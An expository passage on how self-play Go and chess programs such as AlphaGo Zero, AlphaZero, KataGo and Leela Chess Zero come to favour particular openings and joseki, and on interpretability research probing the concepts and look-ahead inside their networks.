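Joseki would appear far more often if the players had a little judgement. Suppose they still choose at random, but from a short list that always includes the joseki move. The table gives the expected number of appearances in 4.9 million games for DeepMind's shortest and longest joseki. Every row except the first counts mirror-image moves as one choice.

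| Moves on the list each time | 6-move joseki | 12-move joseki |
|---|---|---|
| 361 (every point) | 0.00000002 | practically 0 |
| 13 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 5 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 6,700 | 9 |
| 2 | 77,000 | 1,200 |

A program doesn't have to be strong to narrow its choice to 13 candidates per move, so the first appearance of a six-move joseki is weak evidence that the program favours it, although it does rule out random play. One appearance of a 12-move joseki is better evidence, because it suggests fewer than four serious candidates per move.

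How often the program kept playing a joseki is more informative than when it first played it. The most common of the five joseki peaked at no more than about one game in 250, if DeepMind's plots count games. A player choosing among two or three moves each time would produce a given six-move sequence about that often, since 2.5⁶ is about 244. So the program had discarded nearly all the alternatives at each move but probably still had one or two left. DeepMind chose which joseki to plot, so we can't use these five to estimate what share of human opening theory the program reproduced.

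We cannot tell from these figures whether a second training run would have favoured the same sequences. The best evidence comes from chess, where DeepMind trained the same program several times.

### AlphaZero and five centuries of chess

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* whether the game or chance determines the order in which chess knowledge develops. They followed AlphaZero's network through a million training steps, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, and compared its openings with human games going back to 1475. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, was one of the researchers.

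They measured how varied the first moves were by their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of move *i*. If a player always makes the same first move, H is 0. White has 20 possible first moves, and if all are equally likely, H is 4.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives an equivalent number of equally likely moves, which is easier to picture.

| Player | First-move entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of moves |
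|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after training, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top players, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero's choice of openings did not develop the way people's did. It began by playing every first move and then narrowed its choice. People began with 1. e4, which moves the king's pawn two squares forward, in almost every recorded game, and added 1. d4, 1. c4 and 1. Nf3 over the centuries.

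I would expect two histories that run in opposite directions to end in different places if openings were only a matter of convention.

 1. e4 and 1. d4 nevertheless became favourites in both. Human habit can't have led AlphaZero to them, which makes the quality of the moves the likeliest explanation.

The entropies are only roughly comparable. The earliest human figure comes from 135 games. AlphaZero's training games included noise and random sampling, so its network kept some probability on every first move. Its higher final entropy therefore doesn't mean it had found seven or eight good first moves.

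Familiar openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. AlphaZero fully adopted 1. e4 within about 10,000 steps, or 1 percent of its training. Black's four most familiar replies to it (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) had a combined probability of 20 percent at the start, as any four of 20 equally likely moves would, and soon reached 80 percent. After 1. e4 e5, the network took up 2. d4 and 2. Nf3 at about the same time, then dropped 2. d4 almost as quickly.

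The network had mostly learned the value of the pieces before this, between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Kramnik's impressions, formed before he saw the measurements, fit that timing. In 100 games between the versions from 16,000 and 32,000 steps, he found that the earlier version misjudged exchanges and lost material, while the later one evaluated material soundly. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a sensible first move brings a tangible advantage only once the network has learned enough about piece value. The exact timing also depends on the training settings, such as how often the latest network replaces the one that generates the games.

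### Two answers to the Ruy Lopez

The Ruy Lopez (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5) is one of the oldest chess openings. Black's traditional reply is 3...a6, which attacks the bishop with a pawn. The main alternative is 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, which brings out a knight. McGrath and colleagues trained the network four times from different random seeds and report the probabilities it gave these moves after each run.

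| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3...a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| 3...Nf6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| These two together | 94.7% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| 3...Bc5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Black has 30 legal moves in this position, and every run put about 94 percent of the probability on the same two. Two runs settled on one of them and two on the other. This suggests that the game narrowed the choice to two moves and that chance decided which one each run preferred.

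McGrath and colleagues say there is no major theoretical difference between the two replies, even though AlphaZero strongly preferred the Berlin Defence in the second run. Training can turn a near-tie into a lopsided preference, because each search starts from priors that the network learned from earlier searches. The program probably also gets better at the positions it reaches most often, which makes its favourite look better still. A probability of 90 percent in one run therefore doesn't measure how much better a move is.

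Human preferences are partly accidental too. Players long thought the Berlin Defence slightly worse for Black, and it became fashionable only after Kramnik championed it at the top level. The AlphaZero runs that chose the defence made that choice soon after mastering the basics.

Four runs are too few to say how often training would favour each reply. A two–two split is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. All four runs also used the same network design and search, which may partly explain why they favoured these two replies. That explanation is less likely because people, who learn chess very differently, also regard these two replies as the main ones.

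### How far Go programs agree

DeepMind published joseki timelines for only one run of AlphaGo Zero, so there is no equivalent table for Go. The closest substitute for a second run is Leela Zero, which was trained separately. It came to prefer a knight's move after the 3-3 invasion, as AlphaGo Zero probably did. This agreement on a line that people had neglected is good evidence that the line is strong, at least for programs of this type.

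AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master sometimes played different moves in the same opening position. sorin compared their replies after an opponent had approached a stone on the 4-4 point from both sides. Master usually made a solid connection that protected the corner. Zero tended to attach a stone to one of the attackers, which made its position stronger on the outside but weaker in the corner. Master played the attachment once, against the professional Jiang Weijie, so it was among the moves Master considered. The two programs differed in their starting points, handmade features and random numbers, any of which could explain the different replies.

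Neither reply is the traditional human one, a wedge between the stones. sorin found the wedge in game records from 1881 onwards, including recent professional games in China, Korea and Japan, but in none of AlphaGo's published games. He wondered whether AlphaGo rated the wedge as bad or only slightly inferior. The published games can't show which, because a program playing at full strength will nearly always choose its top move, even if the second is almost as good.

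KataGo gives more detailed ratings because it estimates the score as well as the chance of winning. In the forum discussion *Opening study with KataGo* (Fairbairn and others, 2021), one player examined a well-known modern joseki that starts with the 3-3 invasion. KataGo rated one of the joseki's accepted continuations about a point worse than two alternatives.

Another participant proposed measuring the noise in such ratings by comparing moves that must be equally good on a symmetrical board. KataGo's author, David Wu, ran the test with long searches. The scores differed by less than 0.1 points and the winning chances by up to 0.2 percentage points. A one-point gap is therefore unlikely to be noise of this kind, but Wu pointed out that the program's ratings are consistent "whether 'right' or 'wrong'". Bill Spight, also in the discussion, knew of little research into whether the opening moves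 that programs rate as inferior are mistakes.

Agreement among Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo is weaker evidence than agreement among independently designed programs would be, because all three build on the AlphaZero design. If this kind of search or network tends to overrate the 3-3 invasion, all three could share the error.

### DeepMind's teaching tool

In December 2017 DeepMind released an online tool that showed AlphaGo's estimated winning chances for moves in human openings. The tool was very like an opening book, though AlphaGo itself did not have one. Spight, Fairbairn and other Go players discussed the tool in a forum thread titled *Let's study AlphaGo's opening book*.

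Many of AlphaGo's recommendations led to a 3-3 invasion. Uberdude complained that the main line was often just 15 moves of this invasion, and would have preferred to see how AlphaGo later played against the defender's wall. He also pointed to a recommended contact move that looked crude by human standards, and joked about which professional would first risk ridicule by playing it. Another player asked a professional about the move, and the professional's study group had already decided that it was better than the old joseki.

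The ratings are less useful for small differences. A player called dhu163 would trust a gap of 3 percentage points but thought it risky to draw conclusions from a smaller one. Spight later reached the same threshold for a different program, Leela 11, by checking which gaps persisted when it searched twice as long. By this standard, a human joseki that AlphaGo rated one percentage point below its top-rated option may be just as good. In one such case, dhu163 saw nothing wrong with the human joseki and recommended it as the simpler choice.

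### Why later agreement is weaker evidence

AlphaGo Zero reproduced joseki that people had played for generations, and neither had learned from the other. Professionals now learn openings from AI. They took up the early 3-3 invasion after seeing AlphaGo Master play it. By 2026 they were spending several hours a day with AI programs and had abandoned many old joseki, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报).

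An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose we think a corner move is equally likely to be clearly best or one of two equally good moves. If it is clearly best, a program and a professional each choose it 90 percent of the time. If the two moves are equally good, each picks one at random.

| | Chance that they agree if one move is best | Chance that they agree if the moves are equal | Probability that one move is best, once they agree |
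|---|---|---|---|
| They choose independently | 82% | 50% | 62% |
| The professional copies the program 90% of the time | 98.2% | 95% | 51% |

Agreement raises the probability from 50 to 62 percent if the two reached it independently, but by less than one percentage point after copying, because they would then nearly always agree anyway.

A player can match an AI's moves by copying them or by finding good moves independently. The Yangcheng Evening News reports that Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, studies with AI for more than ten hours a day and that 37.5 percent of his moves match its suggestions, compared with an average of 28.5 percent. Some of that difference may come from memory and some from his finding good moves himself, but the match rate alone can't show how much comes from each.

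People can still test the moves they copy from programs. If a professional adopts one and opponents keep finding ways to punish it, the move will disappear from tournaments. A move's survival is therefore some evidence that it is good, though the opponents' preparation with the same programs weakens that evidence.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul, starting each with two stones on the board. KataGo received only half a point for moving second. In Lantz's interview *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse puts this advantage at about 18 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

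| Game | Opening | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo made an unusual approach to a corner on the third move | KataGo won by resignation |
| 19 July | Shin chose the "flying dagger", a long and complicated joseki | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 21 July | KataGo changed its opening and began on a 3-4 point | Shin won by 11.5 points |

KataGo's third move in the first game was an approach from three spaces away, higher on the board than usual. Shin said afterwards that he hadn't expected it, that his preparation had become useless within two moves, and that he had even felt like asking for a restart. His lead gradually shrank, but the 羊城晚报 report identifies a slip at move 90 as the turning point and doesn't attribute the loss to his opening moves. The surprise seems to have hurt him mainly by unsettling him, as he said himself.

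The third move is weak evidence about Go openings in general. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the last game, gives Shin a 99 percent chance of winning at the start. When a program is that far behind, nearly all its moves have about the same small chance of success, so tiny differences can decide which one it plays. A move that complicates the game may also suit a player who needs the opponent to make mistakes, but be no use in an even game. Morse at first suspected that KataGo was using a special mode for handicap games, but later said that its handicap features had been turned down for the match.

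Shin and KataGo followed the same joseki in the second game, but they did not arrive at it independently. Shin had worked on his strategy for more than a month, according to 정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*, a column in a South Korean financial newspaper. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that he chose the flying dagger because it fills a large part of the board early and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. Morse says Shin had memorised the right answers from KataGo itself, so his moves in the joseki in effect repeated KataGo's earlier analysis.

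Shin still had to win the rest of the game without a memorised line. KataGo recovered ground in the middle game, and at one point he thought he was losing. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reported that the win made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. The result is evidence of his strength with a two-stone start, but it doesn't show whether he would have found the flying dagger without KataGo.

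### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would be to repeat the Ruy Lopez comparison in Go with many more runs. Researchers could train 20 programs from different random seeds, without human games, and record how each plays the corners. If two replies were equally good and each run settled on one by chance, all 20 would agree in only about two of every million such experiments. Unanimity would therefore rule out chance, while an even split would suggest that the replies are nearly equal in strength. KataGo's faster training makes this experiment much cheaper than it would have been in 2017.

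Researchers could tell whether the agreement came from the game or the method only if some of the programs had a different design, such as a transformer instead of a convolutional network. For the comparison with people, they should use only professional games from before 2016.

Researchers would also have to measure how much the choice of joseki affects who wins. One way is to have strong programs play games from each of two rival joseki and compare the win rates. Detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about 20,000 games from each starting position. If training runs settled on different joseki and the win rates showed no difference, chance would be a good explanation for the split. If one joseki won clearly more often, the runs that settled on the other one had failed to find the better move.

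A 7×7 board would allow a stricter test, because the main lines in KataGo's opening book for that size hardly changed as the book grew. Researchers could separate the positions where the book gives a single best move from those where several moves are equally good, and then train new programs from scratch. If the game dictates the opening wherever a single move is best, the programs should agree in those positions and differ only in the others.

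## Whether human concepts are inside the network and in use

When a program plays a joseki, the knowledge behind the move may come from the network's weights or from search during the game. Knowledge in the weights could take a form that a Go player would recognise, such as an estimate of a wall's value, or a form that nobody has named. Most research on this is about chess, where existing programs can calculate many human concepts automatically.

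### AlphaGo Zero's network without search

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Under the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The formula isn't reliable for gaps this large, but the program clearly owed much of its strength to search.

The network was still a strong player without search. Silver and colleagues rated it only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which did use search. That gap corresponds to the network winning about 37 percent of their games. Later networks are stronger. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) cites an estimate that KataGo's 2022 network played at the level of a top-100 European player without search.

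These ratings are based on the results of whole games, so they give little information about openings in particular. Most of the 2,130 points could come from middle-game fights. Search probably helped the network least in the opening, because every training game started from the same empty board and similar early positions came up repeatedly. Comparing the network's top move with the search's choice, separately for the first 30 moves and the rest of the game, would test this. If they agreed on 90 percent of early moves but only 60 percent of later ones, the network would have stored most of what the search plays in the opening.

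Much of the search consists of applying the network to positions further ahead, so it would also be wrong to treat the 2,130 points as knowledge held outside the network.

### How a sparse linear probe works

McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's chess network. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many of their concepts from the handmade evaluation rules of Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more for features such as forks, pins and pawn structure.

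For a concept with a range of values, the procedure was as follows:

1. Take 100,000 positions from a database of human games and calculate the concept's value *c* for each.
2. Run each position through the network and record the activations *z* after one layer. There are 16,384 of these numbers, 256 for each of the 64 squares.
3. Find weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring w · z + b as close as possible to *c*.
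4. Test the result on 30,000 other positions.

The probe is linear because it only multiplies the activations by weights and adds them up. To make it sparse, the researchers minimised

(1/N) Σ(w · z + b − c)² + λ(Σ|w| + |b|),

where N is the number of positions. The first part is the average squared error. The second penalises every weight that isn't zero, so the probe ends up using a small share of the activations. A more powerful probe might learn to calculate the concept by itself, and its success would then be poor evidence about AlphaZero.

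The score on the test positions is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Suppose the true values for five positions are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the probe predicts −1, −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 1. The squared errors add up to 2.5 and the squared distances from the average to 10, so r² is 0.75.

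The board already contains all the information about a concept, and no layer can add to it, so a probe measures how easy the concept is to read. McGrath and colleagues give the example of an encrypted picture, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to make sense of. They therefore also trained probes to read concepts from the raw board, and others to predict random numbers. If a concept is easier to read from a later layer than from the board, the network has partly computed it.

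### Which chess concepts the probes could read

McGrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in training. The results varied a lot between concepts:

| Concept | Result |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's overall score for the position | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Accuracy rises through the whole network |
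| Stockfish's score for threats | Peaks in an early layer, then falls sharply |
| Stockfish's adjustment for unequal combinations of pieces | Peaks in an early layer, then falls sharply |
| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Low accuracy even at its peak |

Many of the concepts became easier to read from the network after about 32,000 training steps, around the time when AlphaZero adopted familiar openings. A second training run gave similar results, although AlphaZero's runs differed in how they answered the Ruy Lopez. The concepts therefore seem to depend less on chance than the choice between two good opening moves does.

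The result for checkmate threats suggests that the network computes at least one of the opponent's possible moves without help from the search. A researcher who examined only the last layer would miss the concepts that fade before that point. These may be intermediate steps that later layers use and then either discard or store in a form that a linear probe can't read.

A failed probe is also only weak evidence that a concept is absent. The concepts the probes missed often involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the penalty on the probe's weights may cause this, because a board usually has more pawns than other pieces and the probe must use more activations to track them.

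The probe's errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score followed a pattern. The most extreme errors included 12 positions that the probe rated as better for White than Stockfish did, and White could take Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search continues until the exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The network therefore contains something close to Stockfish's score, but adjusted for exchanges that AlphaZero's search may not finish.

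McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe finds a correlation and may have picked up a related concept that usually occurs with the intended one. They also note that no r² threshold guarantees that a concept is present.

Changing the board can't easily show whether the network uses a particular concept, because chess concepts are linked. If a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so two concepts change at once. Researchers can change the network's activations instead, but this may put the network into a state that no real position produces, and its output may then be meaningless.

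### Concepts that win games of Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used probes and tests of play to study an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with a chain of pieces. Hex players learn patterns such as the *bridge*, in which two pieces have two possible links between them, so if the opponent blocks one, the player can take the other.

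The researchers probed for nine such concepts. As a control, they trained probes on boards with shuffled cells, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns. They also built 100 test boards for each concept. On the boards for patterns that help a player connect, the agent could win only by using the pattern correctly. By the end of training, it used all of these patterns to win.

The agent did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. In about a quarter of the tests, the fully trained agent still wasted moves on them. A wasted move does no harm if the game is already decided, and the training rewarded only winning. A program can therefore lack a concept that people find useful because winning doesn't require it.

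The agent began to pass the tests with search before its network could pass them alone, and before the probes improved. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search seems to find concepts first and the network then learns them. AlphaGo Zero's joseki could have developed the same way, because its network also learned to predict the search's choices.

These tests show that the agent could use a pattern and that the pattern could be read from its network, but not that one depended on the other. Lovering and colleagues point out that they didn't check whether failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board led to a mistake there.

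### Future moves inside a chess network

Changing a network's activations can test that dependence. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program similar to AlphaZero. They switched off its search to see whether the network alone takes future moves into account. The network is a transformer with separate activations for each square, so the researchers could change the activations for one square at a time.

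The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. They made an altered copy of each puzzle, for example by adding or removing one piece, so that the network's top move changed. While the network processed the original, they replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the probability of the correct move fell, the replaced activations had carried information the network used to choose that move.

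The square that stood out in the middle layers was the one where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing its activations in layer 10 reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 percent. Doing the same to the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 percent.

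Jenner and colleagues also found a connection, one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, that often carries information from the square of that future move back to the square of the first move. In more than 10 percent of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 percent. A probe could read the player's next move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent when the probe was used on a network with random weights.

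This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the network's choice changed when the researchers removed the information. It also complicates the comparison of AlphaGo Zero with and without search, since a network that runs only once per move may still look ahead to some extent internally. However, Jenner and colleagues chose difficult tactical puzzles that the network had solved, and a network could respond to a familiar opening position without looking ahead.

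Their experiments followed a single line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the same network also processes alternative lines. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one good line, the network often switched to another. Using a probe, he could also detect moves as far ahead as the player's fourth, though with low accuracy at that distance.

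Cruz found that the mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The part of the network that Jenner and colleagues singled out mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. The mechanism can also vary with skill. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that the parts responsible for knight forks lie deeper in a chess network at higher Elo ratings. A finding about one kind of move at one level of play may therefore not hold for others.

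### Correct moves that the network overrides

A network can compute the right move and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified Leela Chess Zero's top-ranked move after each layer by feeding that layer's activations directly to the output stage. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output.

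They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as usual. In 97 percent of them, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of the puzzles, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favored safe moves too strongly. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. With this change, the network solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Favoring safe moves probably helps in ordinary games, but puzzles tend to be exceptions.

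A network that doesn't play a joseki may therefore still contain the knowledge to find it. Researchers also can't predict a move just by finding a concept in the middle layers, even if that concept affects the output.

### What researchers have found in Go networks

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) came closest to studying joseki in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. They collected 9,524 full-size games with about 458,000 comments by volunteer reviewers. They then trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a particular Go term. They did this for two networks, one that had learned from human games and ELF OpenGo, which had learned from self-play.

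To compute the scores in this table, take one random position whose comment contains the word and one whose comment doesn't. The score is the probability that the probe ranks the first position higher, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Word in the comment | Human-trained network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | 0.80 | 0.86 |
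| Wall | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Comments about joseki were as predictable from the self-play network as from the one that had imitated people. This would be expected if self-play leads to similar concepts, but a simpler explanation is that the probes may only be detecting early positions. People talk about joseki and fuseki early in a game, when there are few stones on the board. Suppose reviewers comment evenly throughout the game and mention joseki only in the first fifth. A probe that could tell only whether a position came from that first fifth would score about 0.90, higher than the real probes did.

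Tomlin and colleagues found that Go terms were generally easiest to predict from later layers, which suggests that the probes used more than the number of stones. But one of their control words, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, about as high as "joseki". The researchers do not claim that either network uses what the probes found.

Du tested whether a Go network, Leela Zero, uses a human concept, but studied ladders instead of joseki. A small set of components was responsible for the network's evaluation of whether a ladder works, and one channel, a grid of activations covering the board, was by far the most important. Du chose Leela Zero partly because KataGo receives information about ladders as input, which would have made the question much less interesting.

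Du found that Leela Zero stores some information in ways that have no obvious counterpart in human thinking. The network uses the top edge of the board to store information about the probability of passing, and checkerboard patterns to store information about who is winning. A human concept can therefore be present in a form that people might not think to look for.

There is very little other work of this kind on Go. In their review of research on game-playing networks, Sandmann and colleagues discussed only one study of a Go network's layers, Du's. No published experiment appears to have changed a network's representation of a joseki, or of the influence a joseki creates, and measured the effect on the network's opening moves.

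### Concepts taught to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that people have already defined. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Lisa Schut and colleagues instead extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The players attempted puzzles that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles of the same type, on which all four did better.

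This suggests that experts can pick up some of what AlphaZero learned, even if human theory had no name for it. But four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with that type of puzzle. A grandmaster may also find AlphaZero's move for a reason other than the concept the researchers extracted.

### Filan's challenge

Daniel Filan (2021) set a much higher standard in *Challenge*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Filan challenged readers to learn all the knowledge of Go that the best Go program contains. Someone who succeeded could predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent who copies its moves. They could also write a new program that plays the same way without copying the network's numbers.

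Many of the replies to *Challenge* doubted that this was possible or even well defined. The commenter interstice suggested that part of the program's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features. If the weights followed no simpler pattern, there would be nothing more to understand about them. Others objected that "know" means something different for a person than for a network. Filan responded to one proposed definition by saying that finding a satisfactory definition was part of the challenge.

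Another commenter, Nisan, asked whether one could compress the program's knowledge into a one-year course for professionals. Schut and colleagues did something similar for a handful of chess concepts, but these are only a small part of what AlphaZero knows. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) criticises studies of look-ahead in chess networks for describing particular mechanisms instead of the whole algorithm. It attempts a fuller description of a much simpler network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game.

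A smaller version of Filan's challenge would be realistic for openings. Researchers could study KataGo's network and then predict which joseki it will choose in 100 new whole-board positions. They would need to know which features of the board the network responds to and how it weighs them.

### Testing whether a network uses influence to choose a joseki

Such a project could begin with a better probe for joseki. Researchers would collect positions with the same number of stones. Half would contain a joseki, and the other half the same corner with one stone shifted by a point, so a probe that only counted stones would do no better than guessing.

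Researchers could then test whether the network uses a concept such as influence when it chooses between joseki. Suppose two positions have the same corner, but one also has a wall on the far side of the board that makes a different continuation best. Suppose also that, with search switched off, the network gives that continuation a probability of 70 percent with the wall and 10 percent without it. The researchers would find the activations that seem to represent the wall's influence on the corner and copy them into the network as it processes the position without the wall.

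If the probability rose from 10 to 60 percent, while equally large changes to other activations left it near 10, the network would be using something like influence to choose its joseki. If the probability didn't change, the researchers might have copied the wrong activations, so one failure wouldn't be conclusive. Repeated failures in positions where the network clearly responded to the wall would suggest that it relies on something other than the human concept.

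Leela Zero would suit this experiment because it learned from self-play and had no hand-coded features for influence or ladders. Repeating the test on a network trained on human games would show whether the two networks use the same concept when they play the same joseki.

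## Openings and patterns that self-play failed to learn

A program may open well because it has learned how Go works in general, or because it has practised the kinds of positions its own openings lead to. It is hard to tell which from ordinary games. The difference should appear in positions that self-play rarely produces and in patterns that a person can learn from a few examples. Programs at least as strong as the best professionals have failed in both, including in a corner opening.

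### Ladders

A ladder starts when a stone has only two empty points next to it. The attacker fills one and threatens to capture. The defender extends, which gives the stones two empty points again, and the attacker blocks from the other side. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board until the defender's chain reaches the edge, where the attacker captures it. If another of the defender's stones lies in the path, the chain connects to it and escapes, leaving the attacker with many weak stones. Misreading a ladder can therefore ruin a joseki that depends on it.

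Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in training, but they gave no measurements. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) measured ladder mistakes while retraining Facebook's version of AlphaZero from random weights on about 20 million self-play games. The researchers tested the network on 100 ladder positions throughout the run. Mistakes generally became rarer while the learning rate (the size of the training adjustments) was constant, increased when the researchers lowered it, and then became rarer again. The network still made mistakes late in training. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move generally reduced them but didn't eliminate them.

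An earlier model from the same project had beaten four top-30 professionals 20–0. In some of those games, the program's estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage but couldn't keep it. Agreement with human moves didn't reveal the problem either. The retrained network matched about 46 percent of professionals' moves after only 8 percent of its training and then stopped improving on this measure, long before its trouble with ladders ended.

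Long forced sequences are hard for tree search because it spreads its simulations over several moves at each step. Facebook AI (2019) points out that even if every correct move has a high probability, the probability of choosing all of them in a row is low. If 90 percent of simulations took the correct move at each step, about 4 percent (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042) would reach the end of a 30-move ladder. A ladder across the whole board can take about 60 moves, and only about three of 1,600 simulations would get that far. These estimates are rough because the search changes how it distributes simulations as it runs.

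The network could avoid this problem by recognising the result at a glance, but each convolutional layer with 3×3 filters passes information only one point further across the board, so connecting opposite edges takes 18 layers. The network must also predict the zigzag's path. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack a suitable structure and memorise particular situations instead. If so, each extra length of ladder needs extra training, whereas a person who understands a short ladder can follow a long one.

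Networks can also have trouble learning ladders from the games of people who can read them, so self-play is not the only possible cause. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. They then used a probe to predict from each network's activations whether the stones in a ladder would escape. The probe was right 59 percent of the time for a purely convolutional network and 80 percent for one that also had transformer layers, compared with 50 percent at best for guessing. Human games may teach ladders poorly because strong players seldom play out a ladder that they know will fail.

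### The flying dagger

The flying dagger, a joseki named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, follows the 3-3 invasion. In *Flying dagger tesujis*, KataGo's developer David Wu (posting as lightvector, 2021) thought it might be even more complex than the large-scale joseki that players had traditionally found hardest. He wrote that some of its lines were "outright blind spots" for programs trained without help.

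Self-play can miss a line like this if it depends on several surprising moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line needs three such moves and that none of them looks good until the third has been played. If random noise leads the program to try each one in 1 of 50 games where it could be played, only 1 in 125,000 games that enter the joseki will contain all three. In a game that starts after the second surprising move, the program only has to try the third, so the chance rises to 1 in 50.

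Wu used this kind of shortcut. According to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, the release notes for the resulting networks, 5 to 10 percent of the training used human and other outside positions. Some served only as starting points for self-play games. Others came with a hint, a possibly good move that the search had to examine more deeply than usual. KataGo still played all the training games against itself, and it could reject a hinted move that the search found bad.

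Wu hoped that the new networks would understand the flying dagger much better, though still imperfectly. They were not clearly stronger overall, and some may have been slightly weaker in games against other versions of KataGo. KataGo's release notes suggest that the networks had to use some of their capacity for shapes that seldom arose in those games. A program can therefore badly misunderstand an opening with little effect on its rating, as long as its opponents don't play it.

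Researchers had trained the vision transformer to play without convolution, and its training included none of KataGo's outside positions. *Vision transformer* describes two games that the program later played against Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, searching 65,536 positions per move. In the first, Li started the flying dagger. The program made slight errors up to move 33 and larger ones at moves 34, 36 and 38. By move 61 Li had a considerable advantage, and the program eventually resigned.

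Li agreed to avoid the joseki that had defeated the program when they played a rematch. The program still didn't avoid it, and its move 11 allowed Li to start it again, but he chose a simpler sequence. The program won by 4 points after a long, close game. It had also beaten Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. These wins suggest that its loss to Li wasn't due to a general weakness against professionals.

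These games are almost an experiment on where opening knowledge comes from. Both programs learned by self-play, but only KataGo had also practised from outside positions chosen to correct this weakness. The other program failed in the same joseki, which suggests that the rules and self-play are not always enough to find good openings.

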